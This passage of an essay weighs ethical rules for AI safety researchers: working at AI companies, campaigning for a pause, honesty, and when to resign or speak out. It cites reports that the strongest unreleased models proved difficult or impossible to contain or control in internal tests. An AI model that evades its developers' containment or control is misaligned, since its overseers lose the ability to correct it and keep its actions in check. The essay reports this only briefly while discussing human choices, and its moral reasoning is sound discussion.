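|---|---|---|---|
| Assassinating an elected leader | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Ukraine keeping its army | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Misinformation in a good cause | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Working for an AI company | Barred | Allowed | Allowed, if rivals would gain from a refusal |

Alexander isn't fully satisfied with the third test either. If he learned that honesty was losing his political causes 10% of their votes, he would still think misinformation was wrong. But he can't say what percentage would be enough to justify it, and he doubts that an act could change from forbidden to permitted at a particular percentage.

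He thinks the norm against supporting AI companies is already thoroughly broken, because the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He also sees no group that is holding back from the least responsible companies and would lose out if others helped the most responsible ones. He admits that this reasoning would also justify working as a slightly less brutal camp guard. He thinks refusing that job requires acting as if everyone would follow the same rule, which brings back the problem about Ukraine.

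A norm against mass politics hardly exists. Alexander still thinks it would be bad if the pause movement became as scummy as the worst existing movements, and he suggests that it should behave no worse than average, or no worse than its direct opponents. He concludes that neither side currently falls below its standard. He ends with the early Christians, who would have done the right thing in every case, including unilateral disarmament.

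On a strict reading of Alexander's third test, the guard is wrong to take the job after all. A country without an army is at the mercy of its enemies, but a guard who refuses the job is not. An employee of an AI company can use the same exception as Ukraine only if competition makes refusing dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another of the three Anthropic researchers, said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Each company can say this about the others, so the test may excuse all of them, even if they would all prefer to stop.

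The second bar is easier to deal with. Most of what seems wrong with mass campaigning is dishonesty or violence, and the researcher already has firm rules against both, so she doesn't need a further rule against slogans or TikTok. She can march beside people whose other opinions she dislikes, so long as she doesn't repeat claims she thinks are false, and she can leave if the organisers tolerate threats.

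### Whose beliefs decide whether an act is barred?

*Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that neither bar can apply to everyone. Nobody thinks it is wrong to work for a company that uses AI to help puppies. The bar on working for an AI company makes sense only for people who believe their employer is likely to cause enormous harm, and the bar on campaigning makes sense only for people who intend or expect dishonesty or violence. A critic who thinks an AI company's employee is mistaken about the danger should say so, rather than accuse the employee of breaking a rule that depends on the critic's beliefs.

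Readers objected that this makes the rules less useful. One said that rules coordinate people who disagree, so they have to apply even to people who think a rule is wrong in a particular case. Another said that "thou shalt not kill" gets its strength from being short and clear. The post's author answered that people already read intention into that commandment, since nobody accuses drivers of murder for accepting a small chance of killing someone.

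The author is right about blame, but a rule that depends on a belief can be easy to evade under pressure. Suppose an employee resolves not to work for any company that she thinks has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction. She can keep her job without breaking her rule by lowering her estimate to 9%. A ban on lying also depends on beliefs, since a lie is a statement the speaker thinks is false. But people usually know whether they believe what they are saying, while nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of extinction is 9% or 11%.

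### Rules that get in each other's way

In her essay, Salamon compares ethical rules with the design patterns that programmers use to keep large programs understandable. She thinks that people who try to do good on a large scale by pure consequentialist reasoning often achieve the opposite of what they intended, and that this has happened fairly often in work on AI risk. Rules make the results easier to predict, partly because they stop people from interfering with each other's plans. Property rights, for example, let her buy tea without getting in anyone's way.

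People can also design new rules. Salamon credits the American group Mothers Against Drunk Driving with making "don't drink and drive" seem obvious. The idea of a designated driver helped because it gave everyone another practical way to get home.

She would like a rule for AI that if most experts think something has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, "we probably shouldn't let companies build it." She finds it surprisingly hard to support this wholeheartedly, and thinks that is because it conflicts with other good rules. People also want to avoid giving governments control over technology, to support progress, and to take seriously any invention that might save billions of lives, and they fear that a movement against AI would violate these rules.

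Salamon thinks such conflicts need "bridging" rules, which determine when one value gives way to another. Her examples include the Jewish principle that saving a life takes precedence over keeping the Sabbath. Without bridging rules, she expects people who hate totalitarianism to oppose work on AI safety, and people who want power to use safety as a cover story. She also thinks campaigners who suppress part of what they care about will work with less energy and think less clearly.

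One reader doubted that better rules would have helped in comparable cases, since countries agreed to act against cigarettes, leaded petrol and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only after these had done a lot of visible damage. Salamon conceded that she shouldn't expect a consensus, but she thought her rule about AI conflicted with other values in a way that action on the ozone layer had not.

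Her proposed rule is about what society should let companies build, so it doesn't settle whether an individual should take a job at one. A person can consistently want governments to stop all the companies and work for one until that happens. But an individual might also need a bridging rule to determine when concern about extinction should take precedence over loyalty to an employer, a duty of confidence, or the good they might do by staying.

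### Where Moore's "never" stops

Moore's "never" applied only to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised, so that question is hard to settle with a firm rule. The rule against fraud meets both conditions. Most businesses don't spend their customers' deposits, and one that does has an advantage because the rest are honest.

A rule against working for an AI company fails the second condition. It might be useful if everyone followed it, at least if AI is as dangerous as supporters of a pause think. But hardly anyone follows it now, and *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* explains that an action's usefulness most often depends on many people doing it.

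An example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that companies employ 10,000 people to build dangerous models, and that the risk of catastrophe would fall by 5 percentage points if all of them refused. On average, each refusal would be worth

5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005 percentage points

But if only one person leaves, her employer can replace her. If the replacement is 90% as productive, her departure lowers the risk by only a tenth of that amount, or 0.00005 points. If she had been working on safety, her departure might raise the risk. She can't measure effects this small, and she can't avoid the problem by assuming everyone will do the same, because they won't.

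Moore allowed that one person's example may still help to weaken a bad custom. Coxon's example may have mattered much more than the labour lost when he resigned. His post about resigning had over 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), far more attention than most people get when they resign.

Moore thought that people should judge by the likely results when no established and useful rule covers a case. His argument therefore neither forbids nor recommends taking a safety job at an AI company, and a researcher offered one has to judge for herself. The argument from error doesn't favour either answer, because nobody knows whether people in this position are usually wrong to join or wrong to refuse. Trust doesn't settle the question either, because some people will trust a safety researcher less if an AI company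 pays her, while others will trust her more because she has seen the models. She can therefore give at most some weight to a general reluctance to work for such companies, unless she ties it to something more definite than the name of the employer.

### Doubts about the strongest models

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI faced this choice in late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal was to keep the best models for internal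 use.

Several employees, speaking anonymously, told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills didn't estimate what share of the staff agreed with them. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

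Suppose the researcher works for one of these companies and is testing a model that she thinks should never be released. The results are worrying but not quite bad enough to stop the release under the company's rules. She could change a few scores to block it. The temptation is the same as in the close vote, though the stakes seem higher and the decision is nearer. Her rule against misleading people who rely on her results still applies, because her managers rely on the scores. If they learned that safety staff altered results to block releases, they would discount genuine bad results too. She can report the true scores, add that she thinks the standard is too low, and refuse to sign an approval.

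The rule against misleading people doesn't tell her whether to stay. The three researchers who spoke out in September made different choices. Coxon resigned and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Marks also spoke publicly while employed there, and said more senior staff tended to be more worried. So, at least at that time, people could stay at Anthropic without hiding what they thought of the risk.

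### A rule on staying, leaving and speaking out

When a dangerous release seems imminent, an employee is likely to be frightened, and she may have a lot of money at stake. So, as with exceptions to her other rules, she would do better to decide beforehand what would make her leave, and to choose conditions that other people can check.

"I will leave if the risk becomes unacceptable" is too vague, since she can keep revising what she accepts. She could instead resolve to leave if the company:

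- asks her to sign a safety statement that she believes is false,
- uses or releases a model that has failed the company's own published safety standard, or
- punishes someone for reporting a safety problem through the proper channels.

The second condition covers use as well as release because of the proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. If it covered only public releases, a company could rely on an uncontrollable model for its own research and she would have no agreed reason to leave. A company could also weaken its published standard, so she should keep a copy of the version in force when she made her resolution.

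She should write this down before she has much to lose. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited until their shares vested. If she finds excellent reasons in her fifth month to stay until the seventh, she should suspect that the shares are influencing her judgment. Speaking out can also bring fame and the admiration of friends, so she should be suspicious too if she concludes that her conscience requires the most dramatic exit available.

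She can refuse to sign a false statement under any circumstances, because that condition of her resolution follows from her rule on honesty. Whether she must then resign is less certain. When one of the other conditions is met, a colleague may argue that she is the only person left at the company who can prevent something worse. She should expect this argument, because it can be made to almost every safety researcher at almost every company. But it will occasionally be true, and no general practice of resigning gives her strong evidence against it. A sensible compromise is to leave unless two people she named in advance, both outside the company and without shares in it, advise her to stay for a fixed period. That makes it harder to talk herself out of leaving, without committing her to a resignation that would clearly do harm.

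Her rule about speaking out needs two parts. The first, which can be firm, is that whenever she talks about the risk, she gives the same estimate in public as in private. The second is to protect confidential information, because she has promised to, other people rely on that promise, and publishing details of a dangerous model could help someone misuse it. She could reasonably break the promise only to prevent an imminent and identifiable disaster, after trying the company's own channels and any regulator with the power to act. Even then, she should disclose only what the regulator or the public needs.

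She might also make an agreement with her colleagues. In the example of the 10,000 employees, if 500 left one at a time and the company replaced each with someone 90% as productive, their departures would lower the risk by a total of 0.025 percentage points. If they left together and the company couldn't replace them, they might lower it by 0.25 percentage points. An employee who thinks a lone resignation would achieve nothing could promise to resign if 499 others make the same promise and one of the agreed conditions is met. Her promise could help create a general practice of refusing such work, and she wouldn't have to pretend that one already exists.
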